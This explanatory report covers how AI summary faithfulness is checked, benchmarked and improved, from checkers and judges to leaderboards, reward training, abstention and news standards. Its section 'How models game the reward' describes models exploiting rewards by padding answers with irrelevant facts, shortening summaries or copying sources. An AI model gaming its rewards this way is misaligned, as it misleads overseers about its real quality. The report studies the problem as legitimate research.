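QAGS, a method from 2020, checks a summary using questions about its contents. One program writes questions based on the summary, such as "When did the pool open?" Another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the news report. The method then scores how well the two sets of answers match. In the pool example, the summary gives 1968 but the report gives no date, so the mismatch reveals an unsupported detail.

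Questions based on the summary can't reveal what it left out. A program can write questions from the report instead, such as "On what day did the council vote?", which the Westmouth summary doesn't answer. QuestEval, a later method, uses both kinds of question. In Laban and colleagues' test, the question-based methods were much slower than SummaC, processing 20 to 40 documents a minute compared with about 430.

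FActScore, which researchers introduced in 2023 to check AI-written biographies, splits a text into atomic claims and compares each with a source.

> FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

The Westmouth summary contains four claims: the council voted to close the pool, the vote was seven to four, the closure will save $400,000 a year, and the pool opened in 1968. A checker that compares them with the whole report should accept the first three, for a score of 75%. SummaC scored the same summary 0.45, so scores from different methods aren't comparable.

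The instructions for judging a claim also matter. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the same formula but tells its judge to compare claims with both the supplied text and general knowledge. The judge could then accept the pool's opening date from general knowledge, and the score would mix faithfulness with factual accuracy.

An average can also make a faulty summary look good. *TrueBrief* (2026) applied a faithfulness score to 836 summaries that people had already checked. Summaries with at least one hallucination averaged 0.81, compared with 0.97 for those with none, and some of the summaries with hallucinations got a perfect score.

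### Small checkers and model judges

To check claims, a system needs a model that can decide whether a document supports a statement. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model trained for this by learning to spot realistic factual errors that GPT-4 had invented. With 770 million parameters, it was as accurate as GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

Later small checkers improved on this. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a model with a billion parameters that slightly outscored a MiniCheck model seven times its size, 78.1 to 77.4 on a common test. Its training included written reasoning, and a version without the reasoning scored 57.5.

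The alternative is a model judge, a general language model given instructions for grading. It needs no special training, and anyone can change the instructions. But *Real-World Summarization* found that some judges consistently report too many errors and others too few. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) found that judges generally overestimate faithfulness, and that grading each point of a summary separately works much better than grading the whole summary at once. Judges can also favor longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own text.

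Examples of marked summaries help a judge considerably. FaithJudge shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that it reached 84% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%, although it still tended to miss hallucinations. The test used FaithBench, a set of deliberately difficult cases. Bao and colleagues had found that ordinary detectors were right on only about half of them. But people have to mark up several summaries of an article before FaithJudge can grade a new one, so it isn't much use for breaking news.

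### How researchers test the checkers

Researchers score a checker by how well its verdicts match those of people who have read the same documents. They have published several collections of human labels for this purpose.

| Collection | What people labeled |
|---|---|
| FRANK (2021) | News summaries by nine AI systems, with seven types of error |
| RAGTruth (2024) | Text that language models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported words marked |
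| FaithBench (2024) | Summaries by ten newer models, all of them hard to judge |
| LLM-AggreFact (2024) | Claims from 11 collections, including RAGTruth, with 29,320 in the test set |

Ordinary accuracy is misleading on these collections. About 92% of the RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact are supported, so a program that accepts everything would be right 92% of the time without catching a single error. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy:

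> Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

A program that accepts everything scores 50%, because it accepts all of the supported claims and catches none of the others.

The best published systems now score just under 80% on LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system that combines three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The best single model on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45%. The margin of error is about one point, so the two are tied. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and keep its workings secret, but they published its verdicts, so anyone can recheck the score. The human labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

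On average across the 11 collections, GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. It caught only 58% of unsupported summaries (33 of 57) in the collection most like everyday news summarization, which pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. One of its component models, working alone, caught 21 of the 57. Even so, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy of 76% on this collection was the highest on the leaderboard, and the next best system scored 70%.

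This seems to be because these summaries are mostly right, with one wrong detail such as a time or quantity. GauntletScore corrected 15 of the component model's mistakes on this collection, eight of them by checking the summary one sentence at a time. A simple rule for comparing numbers was less successful. Across the whole test, it caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheaper commercial model that returns a choice and a probability but no text. On 495 claims, Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, too close to separate. But Astra let through 14% of the unsupported claims, while Jev let through 23%. Astra is therefore the better choice for a newsroom that wants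 to catch errors before publication, although it costs 187 times as much, at $8.93 per thousand claims.

The human labels have errors of their own. People often disagree about whether a summary is faithful. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, FRANK's annotators scored 0.53. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that annotators seem to accept summaries that are mostly right.

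To test this, Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four collections. They looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. A strict checker would lose points for catching these errors. Summaries with a sentence flagged by all five models made up 40% of those labeled faithful in one collection but only 2% in the set of full-length news articles, so faulty labels probably don't explain much of the checkers' trouble with news.

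### How checker errors change a reported rate

Suppose an assistant's news summaries contain 1,000 claims, 5% of which are unsupported. A checker flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 50 | 40 |
| Supported | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

The checker flags 13.5% of the claims as unsupported, nearly three times the true rate. Seventy percent of its flags are false alarms, even though it classifies nine claims in ten correctly. Supported claims are so much more common than unsupported ones that a small error rate on them produces more flags than the unsupported claims do.

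If researchers know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, they can work backward to the true rate. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *r* the share the checker reports, *c* the share of unsupported claims it catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. The reported rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

> *r* = *cu* + *f*(1 − *u*)

Solving for *u* gives the correction:

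> *u* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*) = (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges, whose results researchers usually publish uncorrected.

Lee and colleagues also show when a raw rate is too high or too low. The checker in this example overstates the rate of unsupported claims when the true rate is below a third, and understates it above that. It also makes two assistants look more alike than they are. If 10% of a second assistant's claims were unsupported, twice the first assistant's rate, the checker would report 17%, compared with 13.5% for the first.

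A lenient checker misses errors, so the measured rate is too low. Xu and colleagues' grader was too lenient in two of the 100 verdicts that people reviewed. If those 100 were typical, the grader would have flagged about 11 and missed two, so the true rate for AI Overviews would be about 13% instead of 11%. Two mistakes are too few to make that estimate reliable, but they don't suggest that the published figure is too high.

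To estimate *c* and *f* for the formula, researchers need people to label a sample of claims. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labels. With an interval that wide, researchers could barely distinguish an assistant with 5% unsupported claims from one with 10%.

The correction can also make an estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that when *c* and *f* are close together, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the estimates. Measuring a judge's mistakes on one model's answers and applying the result to another's is also risky. On a set of biology exam questions, *c* − *f* for one judge was 0.09 when it graded Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it graded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Using one correction for both models could produce a confident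 result that ranks the wrong model higher.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Public leaderboards apply these checkers to the main language models. For its leaderboard, Vectara tells each model to summarize a text in at most a fifth of its length. The company's detection program, HHEM, then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count toward this rate, so a model could look better by declining difficult texts, but Vectara also publishes how often each model answers, which would reveal this.

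Hobbs and Hinson report that on October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four of the newest models.

Summaries have not necessarily become less faithful. Vectara doesn't give HHEM's catch rate or false-alarm rate in its description of the leaderboard, so readers can't correct the scores for HHEM's errors. If HHEM wrongly flagged even 5% of faithful summaries, false alarms could account for most of GPT-4.1's reported hallucination rate. HHEM may also make more mistakes on some models' writing than on others'.

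### Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can write a long answer using only the document it receives. The tasks include summarizing, rewriting and answering questions, and the documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each answer. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim, or if it is vague and doesn't address the request. The final score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges.

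Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published these scores in December 2025. The companies have since released newer models.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

A year earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) had reported a top score of 83.6% on the same tasks, using a different set of judges. Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on 320 answers that people had already graded, and readers can calculate from the published figures how often each judge was right.

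| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 15% | 99% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 29% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 28% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 68% | 73% |

The 2024 judges accepted most of the unfaithful answers, so the early scores were probably much too high. The new judges catch more but also reject many good answers. If they rejected good answers at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, the average of 83% and 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

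These error rates may not apply to every model. By the same arithmetic, a model whose answers were all unfaithful would still score about 42%, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Either many of o3's answers didn't address the request, or the judges were stricter with it than they were in the test.

Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies, Google and OpenAI, because models tend to favor their own writing. Models from those companies still took the top four places on the leaderboard. The judges' preferences may have helped, but they weren't enough to put every Google and OpenAI model near the top, since GPT-5.1 and o3 did poorly even with an OpenAI model as one of the judges. If Google published each judge's scores separately, readers could see whether the Gemini judge scores Gemini models more favorably. Adding a judge from a company with no model on the leaderboard would also help.

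Models can also rank differently on FACTS Grounding than on Vectara's leaderboard. GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's but much worse on FACTS Grounding, where it scored 45.6% against Gemini's 74.2%. The two leaderboards use different texts, tasks and checkers, any of which could be the cause.

### Errors that faithfulness checks miss

A summary can be faithful to its source and still mislead. Consider this one-sentence summary of the Gazette's report:

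> Four members of Westmouth council voted on Tuesday against closing the Dock Street pool.

The report supports every word of the summary, so FActScore should give it a perfect score. SummaC might lower its score, but only because it combines facts from two sentences of the report. The summary's main flaw is that it omits the seven votes in favor, so a reader could easily think the pool is safe. Only a method that also generates questions from the report, as QuestEval does, is likely to detect the omission, and it would still have to give the result of the vote more weight than details such as the day of the week.

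FACTS Grounding partly guards against omission because it requires an answer to address the request. "The council discussed the pool" would fail this rule, but the sentence about the four votes might pass. Vectara's prompt asks for a concise summary, but its hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the model kept the most important facts.

Leaderboards also give every model the right document. A search engine may instead find an outdated one, as when Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article about a bird flu vaccine trial. A faithfulness checker would probably accept Copilot's claim that the trial was under way, because that was true when the BBC published the article. To catch the error, the checker would also need the article's date and an instruction to compare it with the date of the question.

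## Training and designing systems to make fewer errors

A program that can check a summary against its article can also help train a model to write more faithful summaries. Developers can use it to remove bad examples from the training data or to score the summaries the model writes during training. In some tests, this scoring has cut errors by more than half, though a model trained this way may also learn to leave things out. Companies can also change the system around the model rather than the model itself, for example by checking every quotation before a reader sees it.

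### Removing unfaithful training examples

Early news summarizers learned to invent details partly because the journalists' summaries in their training data contained facts that the articles didn't. An obvious remedy is to drop those summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, tried this with XSum, the collection of BBC articles. They used an entailment model to check every training pair and kept the 60% that passed.

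Filtering the training pairs helped very little. Human raters found 27% of the model's summaries fully supported when it had trained on all the pairs, and 31% when it had trained on the filtered ones. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the difference could be due to chance. The filter was probably too lenient. It passed 60% of the journalists' summaries, but when people rated a sample of these from the test set, they found only 24% fully supported.

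### Rewarding summaries that the article supports

Roit and colleagues got much better results by using the same entailment model in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They started with an ordinary summarizer and scored each new summary in two ways:

> Reward = (1 − α) × support from the article + α × closeness to the original summarizer

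The support score is the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary. The second term is needed because a model could get a high support score without writing a useful summary. For example, "The council held a vote" agrees perfectly with the Westmouth Gazette's report but leaves out the pool. A larger α keeps the model's writing closer to what it was before.

| Training | Passed the entailment model | Fully supported, according to people | Captured what matters, according to people | Approximate length in words |
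|---|---|---|---|---|
| All XSum pairs | 64% | 27% | 62% | 22 |
| Filtered pairs | 75% | 31% | 61% | 21 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 78% | 18 |

With the smaller α, the share of fully supported summaries doubled. The summaries also became shorter and used more of the article's vocabulary, but the model did not copy long passages. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, did exploit the reward by shortening its summaries to about half the length of the journalists'.

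To see what training had changed, the researchers examined 60 summaries for which the entailment model's verdict had flipped, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summarizer had dropped a detail, such as a time or place. In 13, it had used vaguer words, so that two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth." That change is harmless, but another summary no longer mentioned that two people arrested after a boy's death were suspected of manslaughter. Raters still thought the new summaries captured the important information more often than the old ones, so most of the lost details were probably unimportant.

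The method's main weakness is that training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect. In the table, the entailment model passed 95% of the summaries, but people found only 57% fully supported. Of 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 contained a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The entailment model accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it had picked up the same facts in training.

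### Training on pairs of answers

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) automated the marking in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and used FActScore to compare the claims with Wikipedia. In each pair, they marked the biography with the higher share of supported claims as better. Checking the biographies by hand would have been slow and expensive, because professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for each one.

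The share of wrong claims was 10.5% in biographies, down from 25% for the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and 22% in answers to medical questions, down from 36%. The average biography had 17 correct claims instead of 19, and 2 wrong ones instead of 6.4. The writing also became plainer and less conversational, and some biographies no longer told events in order.

The same program graded the training pairs and the results, so the model might have learned only how to score well with that program. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check biographies written by an older model, Llama 1, and the checkers also found that accuracy rose, from 58% to 85%.

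These experiments measured factual accuracy against Wikipedia, which won't cover a local event from the night before. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) applied the idea to news summaries and checked them against the articles they summarized. Each model wrote two nearly identical summaries of an XSum article, so that they would differ more in facts than in style. Two lightweight checkers, one of them SummaC, scored both summaries. The researchers kept only the roughly two-thirds of pairs on which the checkers agreed.

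They then graded the results with a third checker, AlignScore, and had a ChatGPT model compare the overall quality of summaries from before and after the training.

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39% |

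BART, the oldest and smallest of the four, improved greatly. The two newer models were already better and gained little, and the ChatGPT judge usually rated their summaries from before training higher because they had more detail. Agreement between checkers also mattered. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama with only one checker, its score fell in three of four attempts.

Training on people's preferences can make summaries less accurate. In the same study, a version of BART trained on people's overall preferences among summaries of Reddit posts scored 73.1, down from 84.9. Ye and colleagues cite earlier findings that people judging overall quality often overlook factual errors, even when told to consider accuracy.

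A preferred answer can still contain a false sentence, which the model then learns along with the rest. *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by having the model learn only from the correct sentences of the better answer and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

### How models game the reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long answers. If the reward is only the share of claims that are correct, an answer with one safe fact scores as well as an answer with 50 correct ones. When they added a reward for detail, models could score well by including correct but irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited many correct facts about immigration law.

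Their solution was to reward accuracy, detail and relevance together. If an answer makes *T* claims and *F* of them are supported, then:

> Reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Because of the logarithm, going from one supported fact to three adds as much to the reward as going from 19 to 39, so padding an answer adds less and less. Across six sets of questions, the hallucination rate (here, the share of claims that a web search didn't support) fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points. Answers contained 23% more supported facts and were no less helpful.

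*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a blunter, all-or-nothing reward. The trained model made fewer claims in its biographies but kept nearly all the correct ones. Its average score on ten tests of general ability was 62.2, about the same as before training (61.6), whereas a graded reward for accuracy lowered the average to 59.6. Chen and colleagues' reward is also graded, but its relevance term guards against some of that decline.

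Models can also raise a faithfulness score by copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained on such scores learn to copy their sources, and that the usual defenses only shift the problem elsewhere. Copied sentences are faithful, but a model that copies one from each of three reports on the Westmouth flood will give three death tolls without explaining how they fit together.

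In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generate short questions whose answers a simple rule can verify, and train the model on those while it also practices longer answers. This mostly avoids the need for a checker that can itself make mistakes. They report better faithfulness to supplied text on 11 tasks, and better results than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

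Rewards may also help explain why reasoning models have had mixed results on faithfulness. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than comparable models without reasoning. They suspect this is because developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding small models only for a correct final answer makes the reasoning behind their correct answers less faithful.

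### Why models guess

All these methods concern what a model writes when it answers, but often it would do better to decline. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace models' factual errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Much local news has the same problem. For example, only one newspaper might report that a town council split seven to four, and nobody could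 work that out from other facts.

Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers try to score well on tests that discourage this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know." On such a test, a model with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. Even with web search, guessing has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

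They propose giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know," and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a level of confidence stated in the instructions. The average score for answering is then:

> *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula. Suppose someone asks when the Dock Street pool will close, and the model has found only last year's story.

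| Chance of being right | Average score, ordinary test | Average score, three-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues want this rule applied to the main tests. Researchers have built many separate tests for hallucination, but a model that guesses will still score higher on all the others than one that doesn't.

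The rule works only if the model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. A model that estimates a 90% chance of being right but is right only half the time will keep answering. The rule also treats each answer as right, wrong or declined, which suits a question about a date better than a summary with nine correct statements and one doubtful one. The model should leave out or flag the doubtful statement in such a summary. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are crude and that there are many other ways to express doubt.

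### Training models to decline

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this rule with a one-point penalty, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. They trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and averaged its results over four sets of factual questions. The model also received retrieved documents, some of them unhelpful.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
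|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Same penalty for wrong answers and declining | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Penalty for wrong answers only | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When declining was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped declining. When declining carried no penalty, wrong answers fell by 29 points and right answers by eight, so users avoided between three and four wrong answers for every right answer they lost. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the question, but it probably is for a question about a voting deadline.

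*KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed reward like this one can also lead a model to decline every question. Once all of its attempts at a question are refusals, they get the same score, and the model has nothing further to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

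A fixed penalty also makes the model equally cautious for every user, although someone checking a sports score needs less caution than someone checking a death toll. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The paper traces the failure of an earlier attempt by other researchers to the usual training method, which compares several answers to the same question and rescales their scores. If those answers include only wrong ones and refusals, the rescaling makes a nine-point penalty look the same as a one-point penalty, so the model can't learn the difference. He and colleagues removed the rescaling and gradually shrank the largest penalties to keep training stable.

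As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. These are averages over eight tests, several of them in mathematics and science. The model did far worse at recalling obscure facts. On one such test, SimpleQA Verified, it missed the requested accuracy by an average of 38 points, and a larger model missed it by 37. A prompt such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" is therefore not a reliable way to make a model's memory safe for news.

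### How often current systems guess

Commercial chatbots, by contrast, declined fewer questions when they gained web search. NewsGuard found that the leading AI tools declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard sees this as a trade-off of searching the web in real time.

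The remaining answers debunked the claim, and their share rose too, from 51% to 65%. So whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much a false answer should count against them. With no penalty, as on an ordinary test, their score rose by 14 points. With one point off for each false answer, it barely changed, from 33 to 30. With Kalai and colleagues' three-point penalty, it fell from −3 to −40.

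The year-on-year comparison is also less reliable than it looks. Euronews (2025) reports that the August 2025 audit used only ten false claims, so one or two hard ones could change the result substantially. A month earlier, the chatbots had repeated false claims only 20% of the time and declined to answer 5% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing more directly. It covers more than 40 topics, and models must answer without looking anything up. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

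The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model guessed on instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The figures below are from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|
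| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Companies can evidently build leading models that seldom guess, and they have made very different choices. But a model that seldom guesses may still answer few questions correctly. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest guessing rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that ranking, at 67%, and an overall score of 43, which implies that it answered 24% of the questions wrongly and guessed on nearly three-quarters of those it couldn't answer. It still came second overall because it answered so many questions correctly, so a penalty of one point per wrong answer evidently leaves plenty of room for guessing.

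These rates are for models without a search engine. An assistant that has searched and found last year's story about the pool may be more inclined to answer, since it has something to cite.

### Changing the system around the model

Most news organizations and many app makers can't retrain a model, but they can change what it receives and what happens to its draft. Quotations are the easiest place to start. A program can search the retrieved pages for the exact words of every passage the draft puts in quotation marks. If the words aren't there, the system can delete the quotation marks or have the model try again.

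String matching, which checks whether a quotation appears word for word in the source, would have caught Perplexity's altered quotation about the Birmingham strike. It doesn't check who said the words, so the system has to do that separately. The system also needs an exception for translated quotations, which are common in international news and never match the original.

A more thorough change is to have the model choose its evidence before it writes. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a method in which the model marks the relevant passages in the source documents, plans which passages each sentence will use, and then writes the sentences one at a time from those passages. Each sentence therefore comes with its evidence attached, so no program has to search for it afterward. The researchers applied the method to summaries of several documents and to long answers. The first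 step is the weak point. If the model marks the seven votes for closing the pool but skips the sentence calling the decision provisional, the summary will be wrong even though every citation looks right.

A system can also check and revise the finished draft, but it may delete true statements. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, deleting everything the checker flagged would reduce the unsupported share from 5% to about 1.2%, but it would remove 95 supported claims along with 40 unsupported ones. Having the model search for better evidence before deleting a flagged claim should save some of the supported claims, though each extra search makes the reader wait. Tian and colleagues note that when a system looks up evidence to correct a draft, it is also difficult to settle conflicts between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training.

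Adding publication dates to the pages a model is given takes almost no effort and could help it recognize that a page is years old. The model may still fail to draw the right conclusion from a date, as Copilot did when it gave the date of Pope Francis's death but called him the current pope. Developers could measure the benefit by asking the same questions about ongoing stories with and without the dates.

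Searching in the language of the question should help with stories that only local outlets cover, such as many of those behind the Hindi errors in the BBC test. It can't help if the search engine has indexed few of the relevant pages. When someone asks in English about Hungarian politics, the system should search in Hungarian as well.

The last change is to test a question's premise before answering it. A system could turn "Why did Westmouth close its library?" into "Did Westmouth close its library?" and search for that first. In the Llama experiment described earlier, a separate detector flagged far fewer true premises as false than a model told to be suspicious, but it missed more false ones, so a developer has to decide which mistake is worse. If the system finds a false premise, it should correct the premise and then answer the question the person probably meant to ask.

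## Sourcing standards, reader behaviour and responsibility for errors

AI companies decide for themselves whether to adopt most of the fixes described in the last section. News organizations have written standards for AI answers, but several of these depend on readers opening links and noticing labels, and few do. Courts and regulators have so far dealt more with who may use an article than with whether a summary of it is accurate.

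### What news organizations are asking for

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* bases its standards for a good answer on the criteria from the EBU study, with editorialization counted under opinion. Under these standards, an answer should also convey how certain each claim is, and its sources should be easy to open. The toolkit lists 38 ways an answer can fall short, 14 of which concern sourcing.

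An answer can have some of these faults without containing a false sentence. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, but didn't mention that the commentator was a cousin of JD Vance, the US vice president. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, and left out the constitutional changes that let him stay in office. Gemini also linked to another Gemini chat to support a claim about Greenland.

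AI systems also sometimes credit a news organization with someone else's opinion. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported the criticism. This is a serious problem for a public broadcaster, which is supposed to be impartial.

In May 2025, the EBU (2025) and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, launched News Integrity in the Age of AI, an initiative with a separate set of five principles for how AI companies use journalism. Thousands of news organizations have joined it. The first two principles, as listed by TVBEurope, are that AI companies should use news only with the originator's permission and should fairly recognize its value. The third is that the original source behind an AI answer should be "apparent and accessible," as quoted in The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based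 news* (2025). The other two are that AI tools should draw on a variety of news media and that the AI and news industries should hold formal talks.

Only the third principle directly concerns errors. An AI company could get permission to use every article, pay well for them and still misquote them. But the EBU has also demanded that developers urgently reduce their error rates, according to Heise's *European Broadcasting Union*. The BBC wants them to disclose the "scale and scope" of their errors, as quoted in Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*.

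### Turning the standards into tests

Most of these standards are too vague to enforce as written. For example, it is unclear whether a link to a paywalled article counts as "accessible." The table lists suggested tests that an outsider could run, with examples from Westmouth.

| Standard | Possible test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link to the original report | Open every link and look for the outlet that did the reporting | A sentence about the pool vote links to the Coast Herald's rewrite or the Gazette's homepage |
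| Opinion marked as opinion | Use articles in which people have already marked the opinions | "The closure is a disaster for children," with no speaker |
| Satire marked as satire | Ask about subjects that humor columns have covered | The plan to flood the town hall appears as a real proposal |
| Dates stated | Ask about a changing figure every day for a week | "Twelve people are missing," with no date |
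| Corrections passed on | Ask again an hour, a day and a week after the source corrects a mistake | The answer still gives the saving as $400,000 |
| Error rates published by language | Repeat the company's test with new questions | The company publishes one rate for the whole world |

Perplexity would have failed the satire test at least twice. It cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. In an answer to Radio France, it treated a humor column about arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla as evidence of why people hate the cars.

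Stating a source's date would help even when the system finds an old page. Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately summarized a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024. If the answer had given the story's date, a reader could have seen that the information was two years old.

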